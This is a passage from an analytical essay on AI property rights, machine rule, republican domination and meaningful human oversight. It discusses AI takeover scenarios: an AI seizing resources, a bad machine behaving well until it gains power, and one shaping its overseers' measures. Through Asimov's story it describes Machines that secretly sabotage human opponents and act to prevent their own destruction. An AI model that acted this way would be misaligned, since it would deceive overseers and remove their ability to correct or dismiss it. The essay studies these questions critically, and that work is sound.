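This works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which lets people trade with someone better than them at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the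 dark".

Another weakness of the model is that it treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of them adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is still the better option. Bigger gains from each trade could change that. The numbers are only illustrations, and nobody knows what the real ones would be.

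The game also ends when one side wins, so it leaves out what the winner does with the world afterwards. An AI that had defeated humanity could go on producing things alone, so it would have to weigh what people contribute against what they use up. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade, and that property could help a weaker one become that powerful. They would therefore give AIs duties along with rights, such as not buying weapons or political influence and not improving themselves without human oversight. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private.

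They point out that companies already have these private rights without being human. But companies act through people, who can refuse an order or go to prison and who, like their customers, need a habitable planet.

The hardest problem is trust, because an AI will give up the chance to attack only if it believes that people will respect its property for a very long time. Yet Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that if some AIs did something terrifying, people would probably unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the AIs' rights wouldn't stop them. A peaceful AI would then have to worry about losing everything because of what another AI did. Firmer rights would reassure it, but would leave people less able to redirect the wealth if the 42-year example came true.

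### The case for a ban

In 1279 Edward I of England restricted gifts of land to the Church, partly because a lord could collect a payment when a tenant's heir inherited, but an abbey had no heirs. An AI would also never have to pass its wealth to heirs. People spend their money, divide it in divorces and leave it to children who waste it, whereas software could reinvest nearly everything for centuries. A long run of fast growth is therefore more plausible for a machine than for a family.

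Supporters of a ban on AI legal personhood also want a human to answer for any harm. If an AI were a legal person, a company might give its riskiest work to one that owned very little, so that victims could win in court and still collect nothing. A lawyer quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* said the parent company might be liable, depending on factors such as whether it had kept up corporate formalities. Companies can already do this with subsidiaries, but AIs would make it cheaper. Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, say that "philosophy, law, and common sense all demand" that states draw this line.

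*Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* replies that personhood has possible benefits as well as costs and that lawmakers should avoid making a lasting decision yet. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in objecting that these laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal them. Taking property away from AIs that already had lawyers, employees and trading partners would be much harder than repealing a law. Salib and Goldstein themselves say the best argument against granting rights early is that it might create a point of no return.

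So banning machines from owning property looks like an easier mistake to correct than allowing it, unless a capable AI with nothing to lose will attack, as some argue. In that case, waiting could also do irreversible harm. Ohio's bill declares that AI can't feel anything, but a ban on ownership doesn't require that declaration, because how much wealth machines should control is a separate question from what they may deserve.

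One compromise may be for humans to hold resources on an AI's behalf. In Project Deal, an employee told Claude that it could buy itself a present. It chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3, which Anthropic keeps in the office for it. On a larger scale, human trustees could hold money and spend it on an AI's goals as long as it behaved, and a court could replace the trustees or close the trust. This would give the AI something to lose, but it would have to trust the trustees.

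### Keeping a human claim on the income

A ban on machine ownership wouldn't ensure that ordinary people got any of the money. Kulveit and colleagues mention that people might still share in the growth by owning capital, through government redistribution or through a universal basic income.

A basic income depends on the government that pays it, and a government funded by AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Even a well-established payment can shrink. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

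Giving people shares would make them owners, but they could then sell those shares. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and much of the wealth ended up with company insiders and a few very rich men. A government could forbid people to sell, but then they could not get out of a badly run company.

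National schemes also leave out people in countries without AI companies. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits, such as those above 1% of world output. Companies might agree while such profits are unlikely, because they would expect to pay little. Enforcing the promise against a company that had become that rich would be much harder.

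These schemes would give people an income, but most would give them little say over how the wealth is used. A public fund with voting shares could give them more say. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at company meetings, so a similar fund could vote on how AI companies behave. Its managers would cast those votes, probably with a lot of help from software. The public would control the fund only if a government that disagreed with the managers could replace both them and the software and still run the fund.

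## Would rule by competent and well-meaning machines be wrong?

Most of the dangers discussed so far come from machines that make mistakes, pursue the wrong goals or obey the wrong people. Suppose none of that happens, and the machines mean well and govern better than people do. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1950) imagined something like this in "The Evitable Conflict", a story in *I, Robot*.

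The story is set in 2052, when four Machines manage the world economy, and war and unemployment are over. The Machines must not harm humanity or let it come to harm. Yet small things keep going wrong, such as a canal in Mexico running two months late and a mercury mine in Spain producing too little. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices that the people involved often belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects its members of ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

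Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, thinks he has it backwards. By her account, the Machines have worked out that their own destruction would be the worst thing for humanity, so they are causing the errors themselves to ease their opponents out of important jobs. They do as little harm as they can. For example, one man loses his factory but gets a lesser post elsewhere. After a cave-in, the canal's engineer, Villafranca, insists that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time, which is true if Calvin is right. Nobody believes him, and he quits.

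The Machines rule without police or an army, because control of the economy is enough. Byerley calls this horrible, but Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!"

She has a point. Byerley was about to ban a political movement and make people swear an oath before they could hold a senior job. The Machines kept the peace and caused a few executives to lose their positions. If their rule is wrong, it must be for some reason other than the amount of harm they do.

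### Sparrow's argument from domination

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who also wrote about responsibility for autonomous weapons, offers such a reason. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts with a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970. If computers took control, Minsky said, and we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow thinks this would be terrible even if the computers were excellent owners. He relies on the republican theory of the philosopher Philip Pettit, and his argument goes roughly like this:

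1. People aren't free just because nobody is stopping them from doing what they want. Their freedom has to survive a change of mind by someone more powerful.
2. An agent dominates people to the extent that it can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to respect their interests as they see them.
3. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could interfere in this way and could defeat any attempt to limit its power.
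4. It would therefore dominate people, however kindly it treated them.
5. So people living under it would not be free.

A historical example makes the first two steps easier to accept. In 1850 an English husband owned his wife's wages. A woman with a generous husband might have spent her wages as she pleased, but he could have taken them at any time. Anyone who thinks the law wronged her as well as the wives of mean husbands already accepts much of Sparrow's argument.

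Sparrow considers several ways to avoid this problem. A machine might interfere only when it was in people's interests, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might also ask people what they want and carry out their decision. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that rulers must give reasons that citizens accept and must lose their power if they fail. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

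Sparrow argues that even a guarantee that the machine would never turn on people would not make them free, because it still could if it wanted to. People would be free only if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to. That condition differs very little from a guarantee, and Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He also doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence, and he warns that locking in its motives would make any mistakes in them permanent.

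Sparrow also argues that machine rule would do practical harm. Free citizens can look one another in the eye, but people who depend on a machine's goodwill would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please us. A scientist might quietly drop a study that made the machine look bad. Such behavior seems likely in the first years of machine rule but less likely after two centuries in which the machine had never punished anybody, and by then Sparrow's objection would be almost entirely about people's status.

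### Do existing states fail the same test?

On Pettit's account, a state's power to interfere in its citizens' lives isn't arbitrary when they can effectively contest it, so the argument doesn't condemn all government. Democracies meet this standard only in part. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the unelected European Commission. The European Parliament can take back powers it has delegated, courts can review the Commission's acts, and national governments share in making the laws. Critics still say that voters have no good way to contest what the Commission does. Sparrow's argument therefore implies that the Commission dominates Europeans a little, whereas a dictator dominates his subjects almost completely, and this seems about right.

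Stronger neighbours are a harder case. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and the United States could conquer it within days, yet few Costa Ricans would say they live as America's pets. *Digital Domination* (2025), a defence of republican liberty in AI, quotes an earlier definition of Pettit's, in which a dominator is someone who can interfere "with impunity and at will". The United States could not invade with impunity, because it would lose allies and trade, and its government would probably lose an election. Domination therefore comes in degrees, depending on what the stronger side would lose by interfering, and Sparrow's superintelligence would lose nothing.

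*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that AI agents could develop rules that adapt in real time. Such rules would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power. If a machine adjusted each person's tax rate every hour, even for good reasons, nobody could plan around the rate or show that it was wrong. A machine could avoid this by publishing fixed rules, and the paper accepts that AI might make laws more consistent than they are now.

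### A ruler that people could dismiss

Sparrow's third step assumes that people couldn't remove the machine. If they could, it would be more like a central bank, which has great power and expertise but doesn't dominate the country. According to Rost, central banks are tolerable because legislators can see for themselves whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders, and replace them or change the bank's mandate. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work.

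Rost then imagines giving a superintelligence a similar job, with a narrow mandate, a legal override and regular votes on whether to keep it. All the checks would weaken at once, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the machine's work. The mandate would also tend to grow, because legislators who saw the machine do well at one task would give it others. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers successfully, and people would approve afterwards. Rost warns that human control could then become nominal, even with the override in place.

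Asimov's characters overlook this danger. Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, calls his Machine a labour-saving device and says, "We could do without it, if we had to." Calvin thinks even disobeying it makes no difference, because the Machine predicts each act of disobedience and adjusts its instructions to compensate.

A superintelligence might step down whenever people asked because it wanted to respect their wishes. Rost compares this with the Roman dictators, who took full power in an emergency for at most six months. The most famous, Cincinnatus, resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. But social pressure also pushed dictators to give up power, and a superintelligence might not feel any. If it stepped down only because it chose to, Sparrow would say it had always been people's master, since they had depended on its goodwill.

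So whether a machine dominates people depends on whether they can revoke its role even against its will. They can with most of today's systems. Rost also suggests that several superintelligences might check one another, which could prevent any one of them from ruling alone. But people would then depend on the balance between the machines without controlling it.

### Who would answer for its decisions?

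Villafranca lost his career to a lie, and nobody had to answer for it. In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists Bryson and Theodorou (2019) think machine rulers would generally have this problem. They argue that justice works mostly by deterrence. Sending a murderer to prison comes nowhere near making up for what the victim's partner lost, but it makes other people fear the same punishment. They fear it because pain, isolation and loss of status hurt people so deeply. Bryson and Theodorou doubt that anyone could build a machine that suffers like this, so they want the people who build, own and operate machines to answer for what the machines do.

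This is a good argument about the machines companies sell today, since a company that could blame its software would take less care. It is weaker against a ruler that means well, because deterrence is for those who might otherwise do wrong. A machine could also explain its decision, admit a mistake and compensate the victim, as we expect a responsible official to do. Asimov's Machine does none of this. When Byerley asks about the errors, it tells him that the matter "admits of no explanation".

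The people who appointed the machine could answer for it instead, but that would be fair only if they could dismiss it. The argument from responsibility therefore leads back to whether people can remove the machine.

### If the machine's values are slightly wrong

A well-meaning machine will seek correction when it is wrong about a fact, but one with the wrong values may treat any attempt to change them as a mistake to prevent. People can then correct it only if they have the power to override it.

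Even a small error could matter. Suppose a machine runs a country's hospitals and gives a year of an old person's life 90% of the weight it gives a young person's, while the citizens would weigh them equally. Most of its decisions would be the same under equal weights. But the old patient would lose every close case, and there might be millions of them. Human officials have worse biases, but their biases differ from one official to another, so their errors partly cancel out.

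People could come to trust the machine's values, though it would be hard. They might study its record for decades, or learn to read its goals directly. Rost warns that a machine that understood its overseers much better than they understood it could shape the measures they used to judge it. Its values would also have to change with ours, since a machine that still enforced British opinion of 1950 would be sending gay men to prison.

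If people overcame all these obstacles to trust, the argument from error would no longer apply, because it concerns safety and the machine would be safe. Sparrow's argument would still apply. Even if the wife in 1850 had known for certain that her husband would never touch her wages, they would not have belonged to her.

### Would better results justify handing over power?

Suppose machine government would prevent a million early deaths a year. It is hard to tell the people it would save that they must die to keep everyone else free from domination, especially since the dead have no freedom. Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pet, though he insists that this would be a "threat rather than promise". He therefore treats freedom as very valuable, but accepts that other things could outweigh it.

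One common reply is that expertise doesn't confer a right to rule. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor knows better than her patient what he should eat, but she may not force him to eat it. This reply works against the claim that machines should rule because they know more. It doesn't work against the claim that many people will die unless machines rule, since governments do confine people in quarantine when enough lives depend on it.

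A better reply is that people might be unable to judge the results. Calvin says only the Machines know what is good for humanity, which might be a farming society with fewer people, or even a caste system. The Machines would take people there without telling them, because people would resist. Nobody but the Machines could then tell whether life had improved. Rost makes the same point about any superintelligent ruler. Good results can justify its power only if somebody else can check that they are good.

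Calvin also argues that humanity never had a say in its future, since it was always at the mercy of wars, weather and economic forces it didn't understand. She is right that people control less than they like to think. But a drought doesn't subject people to anyone's will. People have also got better at dealing with such forces, through irrigation and insurance for example, and the Machines end that progress by doing the job for them.

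Losing self-government may itself be a bad result. In the story, the official in charge of Europe compares her region to ancient Greece under Roman rule. "It was a sort of death, but it was restful," she says, and she doesn't seem to mind. Other people would mind very much, and a machine that cared about what people want would have to count that as a reason not to rule.

### Is human supremacy a danger too?

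Daniel Estrada, a philosopher of technology, thinks the demand to put humans first is itself dangerous. *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (Estrada, 2020) defines human supremacy as the view that policy should systematically privilege human interests over others. He chose the term to recall white supremacy, though he says he isn't comparing the experiences of robots with those of oppressed people. He objects to sorting agents into types and ranking them.

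He argues that this practice tends to protect people who already have power. Policies made in the name of "humanity" have often left out most humans. Police and armies now use AI against vulnerable people while governments promise "AI for Humanity". A system that treats robots as an underclass also needs a way to tell who is a robot, so officials would have to classify people too, "if only so they are not mistaken for robots".

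This argument has some merit. One company already scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are human, and anyone who refuses could one day struggle to open a bank account. Estrada also describes human rights activists in Mexico who used Twitter bots to get around state censorship. A law that blocked bots to protect human debate would also have silenced those activists.

But Estrada objects to ranking interests, whereas human dominance concerns power. A government can refuse to let machines rule without deciding that their interests count for nothing, just as it can refuse to let generals rule without despising soldiers. Sparrow condemns unchecked power in any hands, including those of a few people who own the machines, without ranking agents by type.

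### Machines with claims of their own

If the argument from domination doesn't depend on the type of being involved, it might protect machines as well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a human veto over an AI, usable at any time and for any reason, is a textbook case of arbitrary power. If the AI were the kind of being that the principle protects, the veto would be domination.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a machine could be that kind of being without being able to feel, which many philosophers think is required. They follow the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that someone is a person with equal political standing if they have a sense of justice and can form and pursue a view of what makes life good. They think that no current system has both abilities and that none will acquire them by accident, but that developers may soon be able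 to build one that has them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't conclude that such machines should have the same rights as people. They think we would need new political principles, and they don't claim to know what those would be. A machine that could copy itself a million times could win any election held on the principle of one person, one vote. Rawls also assumed that no member of society could dominate the rest, which might not be true if machines were members.

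If machines were persons, they would have a claim to respect, and perhaps to property and a hearing in court. They would have no claim to unchecked power, because no person has one. But the principle that makes it wrong for machines to rule people would also make it wrong to keep these machines forever under human masters who could delete them on a whim.

Joanna Bryson, who wrote with Theodorou about deterrence, thinks we should avoid the problem by never building such machines. She argues that people choose what a machine is like as well as how to treat it, so they can make machines that don't suffer, crave status or fear being switched off. Nobody would then owe the machines anything, and the machines would lose nothing. Building a machine that could suffer or compete with us would wrong both it and us. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a range of political and civil organisations endorsed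 in 2026, similarly says that AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood".

Bryson set out her view in a 2010 essay titled "Robots should be slaves", and later apologised for the word "slaves". Estrada thinks the apology missed the point, because Bryson never objected to slavery itself, only to enslaving the wrong things. That seems unfair to her main argument, which is that we should avoid making robots that could be wronged. Slavery wronged people who already existed and had lives of their own.

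Her proposal is sensible if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that artificial persons won't arise without deliberate design. But somebody may build one anyway, for profit or out of curiosity, and saying that its makers should have refrained won't help that machine. Developers may also be unable to tell whether they have made something that can suffer. In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

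### Dominance for now and dominance for ever

People who agree that humans should stay in charge today may disagree about the next century. In the "constitution" it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development", according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. That wording leaves room for different rules in a later phase.

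The argument from error supports dominance of this temporary kind, and so does a concern for good results. Suppose human government is worth 100 points a year, good machine government 110 and bad machine government nothing. There is a 5% chance that the machine is bad, and a handover is irreversible. Over 1,000 years, people can expect:

| Choice | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Never hand over power | 100,000 |
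| Hand over now | 104,500 |
| Wait ten years, then hand over only if the machine is good | 109,405 |

Waiting does best because a ten-year delay does so little harm compared with a permanent mistake. But this assumes that ten years is enough to find out for certain whether a machine is good. If people learned nothing in that time, waiting would be slightly worse than handing over power at once. A bad machine that wanted power would also have every reason to behave perfectly until it got it.

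Permanent dominance needs a different kind of argument, and some people base theirs on what machines are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote Pope Leo XIV, who wrote in 2026 that AI systems lack a moral conscience because they "do not judge good and evil". That would justify permanent human rule only if no machine could ever make such judgments. Bryson's answer would last only as long as nobody built the machines she opposes.

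Sparrow's argument rules out a machine master for as long as people would be powerless against it, but it doesn't rule out machines sharing power with people under checks that each side could enforce.

Temporary dominance has a problem, since the people in charge would decide when it should end. The League of Nations placed several former German and Ottoman territories under foreign control because their peoples were supposedly "not yet able to stand by themselves". One of them, Namibia, didn't become independent of South Africa until 1990. Nobody owes current machines independence. But if developers ever build artificial persons, the people in charge will find it convenient to answer "not yet", so people should say in advance what evidence would change that answer.

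## What would meaningful human control require?

Keeping humans in charge, whether for now or permanently, requires a form of control that works. The usual proposal is to have a person check the machine's output. This is easy to write into a law or contract, but hundreds of experiments on people working with AI give little reason to think that adding a person is enough.

### What does a person add?

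*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. It reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone, so the average person with help did better than roughly 74% of people without it. But the combinations scored 0.23 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

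So people usually do better with an AI's help, but an AI often does no better with a person's help. The result depends mostly on which of them is better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which discusses the same figures, combinations gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. Someone who is worse than the AI at a task will often overrule it when it is right.

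Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked small samples of their work. Across 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 measurements that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

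Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a loss in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 skin doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study's counts imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it.

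A hospital might still accept slightly lower average accuracy if its doctors caught the machine's most dangerous mistakes. When a doctor in this study had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, but they are worrying because a careful reviewer would check the sources.

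### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, is only one of the mistakes reviewers make. They also reject good advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested.

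People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after getting its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Moderate knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it than knowing very little or a lot. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

In a follow-up that separated good changes from bad ones, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, members of the public wrongly followed the AI in 9% of the trials that counted, and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected good advice in about 45%.

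The cadets' training may have made them less prone to automation bias. But they were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52%, and they took the test three years later. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they can't show that training caused it.

Experts can do far worse than these cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

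A real product that was wrong 30% of the time wouldn't stay in use for long, so we can't infer from these figures how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. But a more accurate machine may make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

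Laziness also plays a part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong one if fixing it took extra effort.

### Supervising an agent

Checking one answer is easier than supervising an agent that takes many steps. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant tried to take 18 actions: 11 that were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 that went beyond the request, including reading private messages, permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

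People in one group had to approve or refuse every action, yet they blocked only 59.6% of the actions that went too far. They spent 142 seconds on the whole day's decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Some of those approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. But even excluding the phone call, the group approved about a third of the actions that went too far, and 12 of 34 people let the assistant read private messages.

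In a second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and referred the rest to the person, including all seven excessive ones. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. People in a third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They did worst, blocking about 40%, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. All three groups felt they had a lot of control.

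Nobody had real money or messages at stake, and Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so the comparison between groups is imperfect. The third group's problem still seems real, because an "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the person is busy, while a "never" rule holds even when the person is tired.

Trying harder may not solve this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they caught few defects as on tasks where they caught many.

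Approval requests are often too frequent or too obscure to be useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and people's files, and found that user approval contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, permission to run a setup script covers whatever the script contains.

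Some evidence is more encouraging. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for the steps that matter. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters made an algorithm's shortlists fairer to women and men. On a scale where higher is fairer, the algorithm alone scored at most 0.699, recruiters who picked from its suggestions scored 0.791, and recruiters who searched by hand scored 0.813.

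*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. A caseworker who knows the people involved and can ask a colleague may do better than a volunteer with eight seconds to decide, or worse if she has been approving the same form for six months.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that these policies can leave people worse off. For example, a government might want to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes, and answer critics by promising that an official will check every result. The objections fade, even though the official can't reliably spot the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official and keep using the algorithm.

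Green would require the agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that one is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

This seems right for new systems, but an agency would have to repeat the test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. An evaluation in the first month would not have shown how they used the tool later. Green's standard should also apply to officials working without an algorithm, because they make mistakes that nobody measures.

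Lauren Kahn, who worked on both aircraft studies, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that putting a human in the loop gives people a false sense of security. She points out that when a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, the pilot must keep both hands off the control stick. The computer sets the best angle for clearing the deck, and a pilot who tried to correct it would make a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible. If this counts as good human control, control can't only mean that a person operates the machine or approves its actions.

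### Tracking and tracing

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. Governments and researchers adopted it without agreeing on what it meant, and *Human-controllable AI* notes that they still haven't.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential answer in 2018. They started from a theory of when people are morally responsible for what they do. On that theory, an action must come from a process that responds to reasons, and the process must be the person's own. They adapted this into two conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate along these lines:

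- **Tracking:** the people and machines together respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who properly understands its abilities, its possible effects and their moral importance.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to changes in temperature but not to changes in humidity alone. A benefits system that tracks need should pay a claimant more if she loses the use of her legs, but not if she only changes her name. An agency can test this by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the payment changes.

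Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. The F/A-18's computer responds to the reason that matters, getting the pilot safely into the air, and the engineers who programmed it understood what it would do. An official who approves 500 decisions a day without understanding any of them may satisfy neither condition. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* similarly distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from control through design and testing that justify trusting the machine.

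Tracking leaves open whose reasons matter. Hiring software might respond perfectly to an employer's wish to avoid women who could become pregnant. The theory can exclude that wish because it isn't a good moral reason, but someone still has to decide which reasons are good, and people disagree about that.

Tracing can be too easy to satisfy, because it requires only one person with the right understanding, who might be an engineer with no power to change anything. It could also be too hard to satisfy if it required someone to understand every calculation inside a large AI model, which nobody does. A sensible reading would require that person to know what the system does well, how it fails and whom it could hurt.

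The two conditions also don't guarantee preponderance, since people might be unable to remove a superintelligence that meets both. To keep the upper hand, humans need revocability as well.

### Four properties that engineers can use

"Respond to moral reasons" isn't an instruction that an engineer can follow. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore derived four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have:

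1. **A stated moral domain.** Designers set out the situations in which the system *ought* to work, as well as those in which it can. A hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use of it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather a self-driving system can handle, and this extends the idea to values.
2. **Compatible pictures of the task.** The people and the AI need to represent the situation, and each other's abilities, in ways that fit together. A driver who thinks the car can see cyclists in the dark, when it can't, won't look out for them.
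3. **Responsibility that matches power.** People should answer for a system only as far as they have the ability and authority to control it.
4. **Links to responsible people.** Each of the AI's actions should connect to the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible.

The third property rules out a lot of current practice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can complete a whole trip by itself, as its manufacturer advertises. The driver must still supervise it constantly and take over when an alarm sounds. If the alarm comes two seconds before a crash, the driver is responsible for preventing the crash but unable to do so. The manufacturer could fix this mismatch by giving the driver more warning or accepting responsibility itself.

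### What is the control for?

People want human control for at least five purposes, and a design that serves one of them may fail another.

| Purpose | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Safety and accuracy | People placed wherever tests show that they reduce mistakes, which may be nowhere near the final decision |
| Responsibility | A person named in advance who knows enough to answer for the result |
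| Morality and dignity | A person who really makes the final decision, above all when it could kill |
| Consent and democratic say | Affected people who can understand, question and reject the system |
| Trust in institutions | People whom the public can see in charge |

If the purpose of human control is safety, a doctor shouldn't have the last word over a diagnostic program when the doctor's involvement makes the diagnoses slightly less accurate. But if the decision is whether to stop treating a dying patient, the family may reasonably want a human to make it, even if the program would be somewhat more accurate. If the purpose is to assign responsibility, a hospital could name the manager who bought the program, although she never sees a patient.

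The last purpose is uncomfortable because the appearance of control can be enough to achieve it. A safety driver in a robot taxi may reassure pedestrians without preventing any accidents. This is harmless if everyone knows what the driver is for, but if the company cites the driver as proof that the taxi is safe, it is doing what Green warns about. Any organisation that promises human oversight should therefore say what purpose the oversight is meant to serve, so others can check whether it does.

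### Six practical needs, and a hiring system

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also describe a hiring system in which applicants record answers to set questions. Software uses their words, voices and faces to score their creativity, conscientiousness and willingness to learn. It learned what to look for from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer chooses a pass mark and the software lists everyone who reached it, but nobody learns how it worked out the scores.

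A recruiter then makes the final decision about whom to hire from the list, but she has no control over the rejections because she never sees the rejected applicants. To give her that control, the employer would have to provide six things.

1. **Information.** She needs to see rejected applicants as well as successful ones, with their interviews and whatever the maker knows about the software's weak points.
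2. **Time.** If 600 people each record 15 minutes, watching them all takes 150 hours. With five hours, she has 30 seconds per person and can do little more than read the scores. She would do better to watch 20 interviews properly, chosen partly at random and partly from people just below the pass mark.
3. **Competence.** She should have hired people for this kind of job before, and should keep judging some applicants before she sees their scores. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends that employers train recruiters in how the software filters people and in when and how to override it.
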